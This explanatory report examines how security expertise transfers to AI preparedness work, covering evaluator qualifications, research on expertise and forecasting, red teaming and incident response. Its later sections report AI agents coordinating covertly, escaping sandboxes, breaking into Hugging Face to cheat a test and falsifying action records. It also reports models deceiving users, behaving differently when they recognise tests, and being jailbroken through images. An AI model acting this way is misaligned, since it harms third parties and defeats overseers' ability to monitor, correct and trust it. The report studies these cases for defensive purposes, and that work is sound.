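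The AI standards that auditors use mostly apply to companies. ISO 42001, which Anthropic's auditor works with, covers how an organisation manages AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* helps auditors assess a model developer's controls. A company could do well in audits based on either document without employing anyone who can design a good test for dangerous capabilities.

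### What the EU expects of evaluation teams

The most specific official standard is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signing brings a "presumption of conformity". This means regulators assume that a company following the Code is complying with the EU's AI Act.

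The safety chapter, European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Teams that evaluate models for these risks must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code gives three "indicative qualifications" for either kind of knowledge:

- a PhD, recognised and peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent experience in research or engineering, relevant to the risk;
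- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a field directly relevant to the risk or, if the field is "nascent", equivalent experience from studying in it or from working in a field with "directly transferable knowledge".

Any one of these is enough, and "indicative" means they are examples rather than a strict minimum. The team as a whole must combine both kinds of knowledge, so machine-learning engineers could meet this requirement for chemical weapons by adding a chemist.

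The clause on nascent fields is the most important for security professionals. Loss of control is surely a nascent field, so a security engineer could qualify to evaluate models for this risk if their knowledge transfers directly. The Code doesn't define "directly transferable", so the lab makes the first judgement about whether it does.

Outside evaluators must meet a higher standard. They need significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and the ability to keep information secure and confidential. A lab must use them unless its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or unless it has searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of an adequate search. The lab's report to the EU's AI Office must explain its choice of evaluator using these criteria.

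The AI Act requires much less. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. This duty concerns a general understanding of AI rather than the ability to evaluate a dangerous model.

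### California and New York

Neither of the main US state laws on frontier AI sets a standard of competence for staff. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how their internal governance ensures that they follow the framework. The law also gives whistleblower protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, but it doesn't specify what these employees need to know.

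New York's RAISE Act is similar after amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must give the regulator the names of three contact people, who need no particular qualifications. The original bill published by the Senate would also have required developers to designate senior staff to be responsible for compliance, but the amended law does not. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and can require developers to publish more information to promote safety and transparency. This information might include their evaluators' qualifications.

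California can also fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework, and New York can fine one up to $3 million for repeat violations. If a lab promised in its framework to use qualified evaluation teams, that promise would therefore be legally enforceable. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the EU Code, already has a section for such a promise.

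### The case for and against a professional qualification

A qualification would help outsiders most. A regulator or journalist can't easily tell whether the people who judged a model safe were competent to do so, and the labs, which can tell, profit from the launch. A respected certificate would give outsiders something to check. It would also help experienced applicants who don't know anyone in the field. A professional body could also support a member who refused to approve a flawed evaluation, as engineering and medical bodies sometimes do.

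The main objection to a recognised qualification is that the knowledge changes too quickly. OpenAI had retired capture-the-flag exercises by the time Astra came out, so a certificate from an August 2025 exam on them would already have been outdated.

This is a good argument against certifying people in particular tests, but the principles of sound testing change much more slowly. Under the EU Code, evaluators should use large enough samples, keep test questions out of training data, repeat tests under different conditions and record how the test differs from the real world. An examiner could have asked about all of these practices ten years ago, and they still help catch mistakes, as they did with Astra's ExploitBench score.

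A harder problem is that nobody yet knows which skills predict good work on risks such as loss of control. An exam that tested the wrong skills would give outsiders false confidence and might shut out unusual candidates who would do the job well. It is therefore too early to require a licence for preparedness work. A voluntary certificate in evaluation methods looks more promising, especially if holders had to renew it every year or two.

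Employers may get a simpler signal, a standard evaluation from mentors, sooner than a recognised qualification. MATS Research's interviewees suggested that every fellow should leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A standard form would make candidates easier to compare, but employers would still need to know and trust the mentor. Filling it in would also take time from senior researchers, who are already in short supply.

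## Can anyone be an expert in a risk that has not happened?

No AI company has yet lost control of recursive self-improvement, so nobody has experience of preventing that, but OpenAI is hiring people to do it. In May 2026, according to Mint, which drew on a Business Insider report, OpenAI advertised for a researcher to think about "problems that might exist in the future, but might not exist now". For that reason, OpenAI considered it especially important that the researcher be "tasteful and strategic".

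### A job that depends on judgement

The job grew out of OpenAI's *Researcher, Loss of Control* (March 2026), a role building safeguards against models that deceive people or resist control. Applicants needed experience in deep learning and significant experience designing safeguards or monitoring systems for advanced AI. OpenAI then rewrote the advertisement around AI self-improvement, at first under the same title. In the new version, earlier work in machine learning or alignment was only a bonus. OpenAI wanted an "exceptional technical executor" with the "strategic and research taste" to set priorities "in domains with weak feedback loops".

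A feedback loop is weak when people learn slowly, or never, whether they made a good decision. An engineer who releases a faulty spam filter hears about it within hours. A researcher who spends a year preparing for a kind of deception that never appears may not find out whether the year was wasted, because the preparation may have prevented it.

The researcher might develop ways to supervise models that are more capable than their supervisors, search large volumes of real use for the worst misbehaviour, or build tools to verify compliance with AI safety agreements that don't exist yet. The job also includes tracking how far OpenAI has automated the work of its own technical staff. No single number measures that, so OpenAI suggested combining several, such as the length of coding task a model can complete, the company's spending on coding models for internal use, and surveys of staff.

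As an example of the judgement it wanted, OpenAI also said the researcher should be able to turn an open-ended aim such as "prepare for future security threats" into a project such as "implement monitors for data poisoning". Data poisoning means tampering with the material a model learns from, for instance to give the model a hidden objective. Colleagues can test such a monitor by poisoning part of a data set and checking whether it detects the tampering, whereas nobody can tell whether they have finished preparing for future threats.

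By autumn, OpenAI had replaced the example, which had a human attacker, with one in which the opponent is the model. The new project was to "stress-test monitors for scheming", which means testing whether a model that secretly pursues its own goals could get past the systems that watch it. The open-ended aim was now to prepare for "future misalignment threats", and OpenAI's summary of the team's work no longer mentioned security measures. These small edits move the job further from what most security professionals have practised.

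The midpoint of the pay range rose by about 19% between May and October. The cyber-risk researcher's pay rose too, so the increase doesn't show that OpenAI had become more worried about self-improvement in particular.

### The press's suspicions

Some journalists took "tasteful and strategic" as a request for political skill. The Bridge Chronicle's *OpenAI Is Paying $445,000 for Researcher Role to Study Self-Improving AI* described one interpretation, that OpenAI wanted someone who could handle the internal politics of a subject likely to attract regulators and bad publicity. IBTimes UK linked the phrase to OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. Overstating the risk could alarm investors months before the sale, while understating it would defeat the purpose of the job.

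Neither outlet had evidence beyond the wording, which has a simpler explanation. Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems, and OpenAI uses it that way further down the same advertisement. But the researcher also has to "secure buy-in" from other staff, and a company that is about to sell shares has an obvious reason to prefer a pessimist who is discreet.

The Bridge Chronicle also raised the concern that outsiders would learn little if the findings stayed inside the company. OpenAI has partly addressed this. It had added external communications to the job by autumn, and in September it published figures on how much AI was speeding up its own research.

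The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) make the risk look less remote than it did in May. By mid-August, AI agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for fewer workdays than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents. OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

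*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 figure as days of research output, but it measures how long the agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest. Still, Kahn reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough to call for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules.

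The process that people fear has therefore begun, though humans still direct it. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Nobody has seen human oversight fail for good, so anyone preparing for that stage has to extrapolate from the current one.

### When experience produces expertise

Psychologists have studied when such judgements deserve trust. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied people whose intuition is excellent, such as fire commanders. They compared their views in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, and found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, and that memory supplies the answer.

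This can only work under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to indicate what is happening or will happen next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn these patterns through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, using signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. People who pick individual shares fail the first condition because the price already reflects any useful public information.

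An environment can be regular without being predictable in every case. Poker and warfare are regular in this sense because the best moves reliably improve the chance of success, even though they often fail. But even a real expert can face a situation that their experience doesn't cover. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a firefighter in a burning skyscraper where the heat shielding around the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged.

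Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that expert performance depends on the task as well as the person. His review found expertise in many fields, including among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tend to do well when tasks are repetitive, provide feedback and concern things rather than human behaviour. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that there is now "a clear consensus" that expertise in decisions exists but emerges only under particular conditions.

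Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm. An auditor may be excellent at checking what customers owe and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. The danger is that neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where their skill ends.

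The poor list includes intelligence analysts, whom AI labs might recruit for safety roles, and personnel selectors, who would recruit them. Kahneman was once a selector, assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure that he could tell who would do well, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. A candidate's confidence about how an AI system will escape control is therefore very weak evidence that the candidate is right.

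This research is about intuition, but people can also reason about things that have never happened. An engineer can calculate that an unbuilt bridge would collapse, and preparedness staff can argue in the same way from how labs train and deploy their models. However, they have no agreed theory of AI behaviour comparable to mechanics, and they have to decide which threat to work on first before one exists. That decision is partly intuitive, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for taste, even though these are the conditions in which Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition least.

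### Four fields compared

The table applies the two conditions to three fields that labs recruit from and to loss of control. Its entries are inferences from the nature of the work, not findings from a study.

| Field | Regular patterns | Quick, clear feedback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Yes, similar flaws recur | Yes, when an attack succeeds | Passes |
| Counter-terrorism | Some, but opponents adapt | Seldom | Passes for narrow tasks |
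| Biosecurity | Yes in the laboratory, few for attacks | Yes for experiments, almost none for attacks | Passes for laboratory work |
| Loss of control | Uncertain, since models keep changing | Only from tests and mild incidents | Fails for the severe case |

A penetration tester usually knows within hours or days whether an attack worked, and finds the same kinds of mistake in one company after another. The feedback is much worse when an attack fails, because the system may be secure or the tester may have missed a flaw. An experienced tester's judgement that a system is breakable therefore deserves more trust than the same person's judgement that it is safe. Labs need both kinds of judgement, but a decision to release a model depends mainly on judging that it is safe.

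Counter-terrorism investigators can learn how groups raise money, recruit and buy materials. They find it harder to learn which suspects would have attacked, because attacks are rare and when the police arrest someone early, nobody finds out what that person would have done. The groups also study failed plots and change their methods, so a cue that was valid five years ago may now be useless.

In biosecurity, a virologist soon learns whether a culture has grown, but very few have had the chance to watch an outsider with a laptop try the same steps. Because the same vocabulary describes both, an expert could easily move from judging whether a culture has grown to judging whether an outsider could grow one, without noticing.

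Nobody can become an expert in severe loss of control through practice, because humanity wouldn't recover from the catastrophe. The intrusions of 2026 provided some real feedback, but a pattern that holds for one generation of models may not hold for the next.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's idea of a wicked environment, in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and infected them. He could take each new case as confirmation of his skill. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would mislead safety staff in a similar way. Each clean result would make them more confident, even though the tests measured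 little except the model's ability to recognise tests.

Weak feedback causes some of the same trouble for AI systems. According to Business Standard, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview that self-improving systems have made rapid gains in games, where outcomes are easy to measure, but that the real world is far messier. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but if progress in alignment is harder to measure than progress in coding, automation may speed up coding much more.

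### How well experts have predicted

If the two conditions are right, specialists should have little advantage in forecasting rare disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has tested this by comparing specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on general questions.

The largest test of this question began in 2022 with a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both did far better than educated members of the public, so the specialists had relevant knowledge, but it gave them almost no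 advantage over skilled generalists.

AI was a partial exception, because both groups underestimated its progress but the superforecasters did so more. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. The biggest surprise was gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Knowledge of the field improved the forecasts here, but not enough for anyone to have planned well from them.

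Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that simple formulas often beat people when the patterns are weak, mainly because formulas are consistent. The median forecast of the whole group did much better than the typical individual, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. These results support OpenAI's plan to estimate the automation of its research from several measurements rather than one person's impression. They don't support using simple rules to forecast catastrophes. The no-change rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and it would always miss the first catastrophe.

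Forecasters who were accurate in the short term were no more or less worried about existential risk than inaccurate ones. Short-term accuracy therefore didn't show whose views on long-term risk to believe, which the institute had hoped it would. A lab can't settle a disagreement about loss of control by checking which staff better predict next year's benchmarks.

The tournament results also suggest that forecasters may agree more when there is a historical record. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams, compares superforecasters' and specialists' estimates of biological risk. The superforecasters generally gave lower numbers, but the two groups were closest on catastrophes from natural pathogens, at 1% and 0.85%. Natural epidemics have a long history, unlike engineered ones. Both groups could still be wrong, even where they agree.

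For its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

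The experts were therefore off by at least five years on the condition that most affected their estimate of the danger. That estimate may still be reasonable, since a model can pass a written test without being much use to a terrorist. The experts also thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% in a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4% if labs kept their models closed and resistant to jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders.

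In 2026, researchers examined the link between test scores and real danger. Active Site, a non-profit, had run a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

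Only 6.6% of the internet group did, and 5.2% of the group with AI. The median virologist had predicted 30% for the internet group and 40% for the AI group. Superforecasters came much closer, with 8% and 16%, and the biosecurity experts were in between. The virologists' error about the internet group is more informative, because those novices had no AI. The virologists probably overestimated them because people who have done a procedure for twenty years forget how hard it was to learn.

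The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, although their ranking stayed the same in most of the checks Parry and colleagues ran. The trial's percentages amount to about five successful people in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI. The models in the trial are also now more than a year old.

In these two studies, people in biosecurity underestimated how fast models would pass a written test and overestimated how much models would help in a laboratory, which suggests that they don't consistently exaggerate or play down the role of AI. In the 2026 study, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the condition for which the earlier panel had estimated 1.5% had by then been met. This hints that forecasters don't revise their estimates when such conditions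 are met, but the evidence is weak because the two studies had different participants and different exact definitions of an outbreak.

The institute's regular panel on AI has had similar trouble forecasting automated research. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers, and one lucky solution would raise the score by about seven percentage points. Even so, the five-year forecast was badly wrong.

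People who forecast AI full time also change their minds quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that his median date for an AI that would make human programmers dispensable had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that such forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a lab that hired based on one of these dates would soon have had to revise its plans.

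### Feedback before the event

One reply is that people can get feedback without waiting for a disaster. Kahneman and Klein partly agree. They attribute fire commanders' skill to virtual as well as real experience, and note that a commander has probably imagined many more fires than he has fought. Pilots train for engine failures in simulators. AI labs can also create their own practice, but how far to trust it depends on what they want to learn.

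The easiest method is Klein's premortem. A team describes its plan, imagines that it has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down the reasons. People find more faults when they treat failure as certain, and doubters feel freer to speak. A lab could do this before every release. It produces good questions but not full feedback, since nobody learns whether the imagined failure would have happened.

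Simulated incidents go further. Suppose that on a Sunday night, without warning its staff, a lab pretends that an agent has copied a set of passwords. The lab can measure how long the monitors take to raise an alarm, and check whether anyone awake has the authority to shut the agent down and whether the shutdown works. These results deserve a good deal of trust because the same staff and equipment would face a real incident, but they can't show that stolen passwords are the right thing to worry about.

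OpenAI's researcher may also deliberately train models to misbehave in ways that the company's public models do not. Researchers call these model organisms, after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. One team gives a model a hidden flaw, and another tries to find it with the auditing methods the lab would use on a real product. Because the first team knows the answer, the second gets the quick and unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. A person could practise on dozens of these models in a year.

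Even if the auditors found the flaw in 20 models out of 20, that wouldn't rule out a miss rate of one in seven, because a team with that miss rate would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The result would also apply only to the kinds of flaw that the first team thought of planting. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training could be subtler, or spread through the model in a way that no one would design.

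That problem of resemblance affects research on expertise in general. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* (Robinson et al., 2022) criticises one laboratory approach to measuring expertise because it has no theory of how similar its problems are to real ones, whose context may vary greatly. The difficulty is worse with model organisms because the real case to compare them with, a highly capable model that schemes against its developers, may not exist yet.

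Artificial feedback, such as planting a scheme to see whether a monitor catches it, is more reliable for testing methods than for estimating risks. If the monitor misses the scheme, the lab has solid evidence of a weakness it should fix. The lab learns less if the monitor catches it, because a real scheme might look different. Running more of these tests would not show how likely models are to start scheming on their own.

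Practice may also make people better at the parts of the job that they can learn. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment in which experts working on a moderately ill-structured problem chose fewer but more revealing pieces of information than novices did, and made more accurate judgements. The researchers hypothesised that experts have the largest advantage on problems of this middle kind, and the smallest on problems with either a very clear structure or hardly any. Turning "prepare for future misalignment threats" into a test of monitors makes the work manageable and, if they are right, also moves the problem into the range where experience helps most.

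Controlled trials such as Active Site's are another source of early feedback. Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed noticeably. This is encouraging, although the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, which may have influenced some of them more than the evidence did.

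Labs could make their own feedback more trustworthy by having staff write down predictions before each test or release, then scoring those predictions. They could also keep models that went wrong by accident and give them to new auditors without saying what was wrong. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because it misled users about its work and acted without permission, would test auditors better than most planted flaws, since nobody designed its faults. But even a large collection of such models would contain only faults that someone had already found.

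## Which security practices carry over to AI risk, and what has to change?

Security teams already work out who might attack and how, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, respond to break-ins, and protect valuable files from thieves and disloyal staff. All four practices help with AI risk, and they need the least change when a person causes the harm. When the model itself causes the harm, labs have to rebuild the parts that depend on knowing what the attacker wants.

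### Threat modelling

In ordinary security, most of a threat model comes from past attacks, including who would want what an organisation has and how they would get it. Microsoft's AI red team describes each attack in five parts: the system, the actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the impact and working backwards, because this is more likely to identify risks that matter in the real world.

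Data extortion is a good example, because labs know a lot about the people who do it. Criminals steal a company's customer records and threaten to publish them unless the company pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several suspected members of a criminal network called ShinyHunters who used Claude for this.

The criminals first needed a credential. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. They then needed control of the victim's systems. In one case, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. The impact was the data they stole. In another case, they took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

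Each step suggests a safeguard. A lab can look for accounts that handle large numbers of other people's credentials, train the model to refuse to help with bulk exports of stolen data, and warn the victims. Banning the criminal's account does not stop an attacker who uses someone else's. In one case, an attacker stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI company would have seen what looked like a legitimate customer's activity, so a lab also has to watch for sudden changes in how its customers use a model.

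A threat model of this kind also rests on assumptions that a lab can check. OpenAI, for example, assumes that a shortage of skilled labour limits serious attacks. Anthropic found that a political hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This supports OpenAI's assumption, although Anthropic reported only its most notable cases and sees only attackers who use Claude.

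The same steps work less well for loss of control. The impact to work backwards from would be severe damage by a model that people can't stop or correct. To cause it, the model would have to get out of its restricted environment, gain access to other systems, avoid detection and keep running when people tried to shut it down. A security professional can describe the first three well, because human intruders do the same things.

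The first difficulty is that nobody knows what a future model will pursue. An extortionist wants money, so a defender can predict what the extortionist will steal and when they are likely to give up. Even when investigators could read the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they gave different explanations of the motive. Hugging Face, in a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

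The second difficulty is estimating the attacker's resources. A defender can estimate how many skilled people a gang has and how long they can work, but a model's abilities change with each round of training, and its copies can pool their work. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI warned organisations to stop assuming that an operation is constrained by human limits on attention and coordination.

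The last steps of the threat model also lack evidence, because no AI model has caused a catastrophe after people tried to stop it. OpenAI's advertisement for a Threat Modeler reflects this, since the company wants "comprehensive" threat models for misuse but only "plausible and convincing" ones for loss of control and self-improvement.

Labs can make more progress by asking which conditions produce the behaviour than by asking what the model wants. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another while planning to cheat. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. Labs can look for and remove conditions such as impossible tasks, a lot of time and a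 way to reach other agents.

This approach depends on incidents to learn from. METR has collected 44 in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR (2026) plotted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what it did to avoid detection. This is a useful start on a record like the one security teams have for human attackers, but it can't provide severe incidents to learn from.

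### Red teaming

By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for staff who played the Soviet side in exercises. In cybersecurity, a red team imitates a particular kind of attacker, usually after agreeing on which systems it may touch and what would count as success.

Much security practice carried over to AI at Microsoft. Its AI red team began in 2018 by looking mostly for conventional security flaws and had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Researchers can calculate which change to an input will make a model misbehave, but this usually requires full access to the model. Simple tricks often worked as well for Microsoft's testers. One model usually refused to give illegal advice when they asked in text, but often complied when they put the same request in an image. The testers also did well by combining small weaknesses across a whole product, as experienced penetration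 testers already do.

Other parts of red teaming had to change. Microsoft's red teamers also imitate users with no bad intentions, because a chatbot can harm someone who only asked it for help. They have to consider a model's abilities too, because a larger model can be easier to attack. It may understand encoded instructions that a smaller model can't read, or follow all instructions more faithfully, including harmful ones. They also have to look for harms that nobody has defined yet, which existing benchmarks can't measure. To find out whether a model could run a scam by itself, they connected it to speech software and built a working automated scammer.

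*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of red teaming. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, along with the research literature, and found no agreement on what a red team should test, who should be on it, what it should publish or what should happen afterwards. Only three of the six exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. Feffer and colleagues argued that treating red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", measures that look protective but do little.

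They also noticed that different testers covered different risks. Members of the public with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, while experts explored other risks in more detail. But the experts also had more time and sometimes had access to models without safeguards, so their backgrounds may not explain the difference. A better experiment would give hackers, machine-learning researchers and domain experts the same model, access and number of hours, then count the serious flaws each group found. A lab could run this cheaply, and the results would help it decide whom to hire.

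Feffer and colleagues proposed questions to answer for every exercise, such as which version of the model is being tested, what the threat model is, whether the testers have the same resources as a real attacker, and who has to fix what they find. Practice has improved on some of these. Testers using Microsoft's five-part description must state the actor and the weakness. OpenAI reported how much time and human help the model had in its Astra tests.

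The way red teaming is organised seems to have improved less. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations, lists unresolved problems that include unclear processes and limited collaboration among domain experts, red teamers, users and automated tools.

Applicants for the job Anthropic advertises as *Staff Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* need experience in penetration testing or similar work, skill with standard tools for attacking websites, and a public record such as reported software flaws. An understanding of AI safety is a bonus. The engineer uses the best methods of traditional security but focuses on "novel abuse unique to advanced AI systems", including abuse of agents and of the tools they use. Some of the work deals with problems that would be familiar at any large online company, such as payment fraud and account manipulation. Of the safety jobs the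 labs advertise, this is probably one of the easiest for a penetration tester to move into.

Red teaming is harder to adapt to loss of control because a model, unlike a computer network, may behave differently when it recognises a test. Most red teamers have never had to deal with this problem. After Claude models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test can't show whether they were reckless or had recognised an exercise.

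### Incident response: the break-in at Hugging Face

When an organisation discovers an intruder, its response team limits the damage, removes the intruder, restores the systems and finds out what went wrong. Events in July 2026 tested this routine at two companies at once.

The first signs appeared at OpenAI in May, when some agents in training that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. An internal team saw this in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. They were probably used to hacking tests producing suspicious traffic.

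The agents' activity then overloaded the service, which failed on 4 July. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the credentials, fixed the flaw they had found and rebuilt it. This was competent security work, but they treated the problem as a compromised server. The leaders of the response didn't realise that the agents had been communicating or why that mattered, although other staff had already seen the communication. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day the agents had a new message board and access to the internet.

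They found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and used them to get into the company's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and connected the two cases on 20 July when it found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

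Hugging Face's response to an AI attacker shows how well ordinary security methods can work. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes closing the flaws, rebuilding machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside forensic specialists and reporting the attack to the police. None of these steps required knowing why the agents had broken in. The main new step was using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff used an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

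The police report raises the still-open question of whether OpenAI's conduct was criminal. Security expert Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why the authorities weren't charging the company under US computer crime law, and compared the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the internet and led to its author's conviction. One of his readers pointed out that prosecutors proved intent in the Morris case, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

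### Who investigated, and what they needed to know

Security specialists did most of the early work. Those at Hugging Face worked with outside forensic experts, and those at OpenAI worked with the security firm CrowdStrike. OpenAI then invited two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

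The table lists the main questions and the kind of knowledge each required. The division is approximate because the teams shared their findings.

| Question | Knowledge needed | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agents get in? | Security | Unknown software flaws and credentials that users had exposed |
| What did they take? | Security | Credentials, five customer datasets and four private code repositories |
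| Have they lost their access? | Security | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Why did they do it? | Model behaviour | To cheat on a test, often because their own task was impossible |
| Did training encourage it? | Model behaviour | OpenAI had rewarded similar cheating by accident |
| Did they hide what they did? | Both | Some altered records of their actions to deceive an automated scorer |

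About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that within hours many had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores. A security specialist who saw only the network traffic would probably have concluded that the attackers were after the data.

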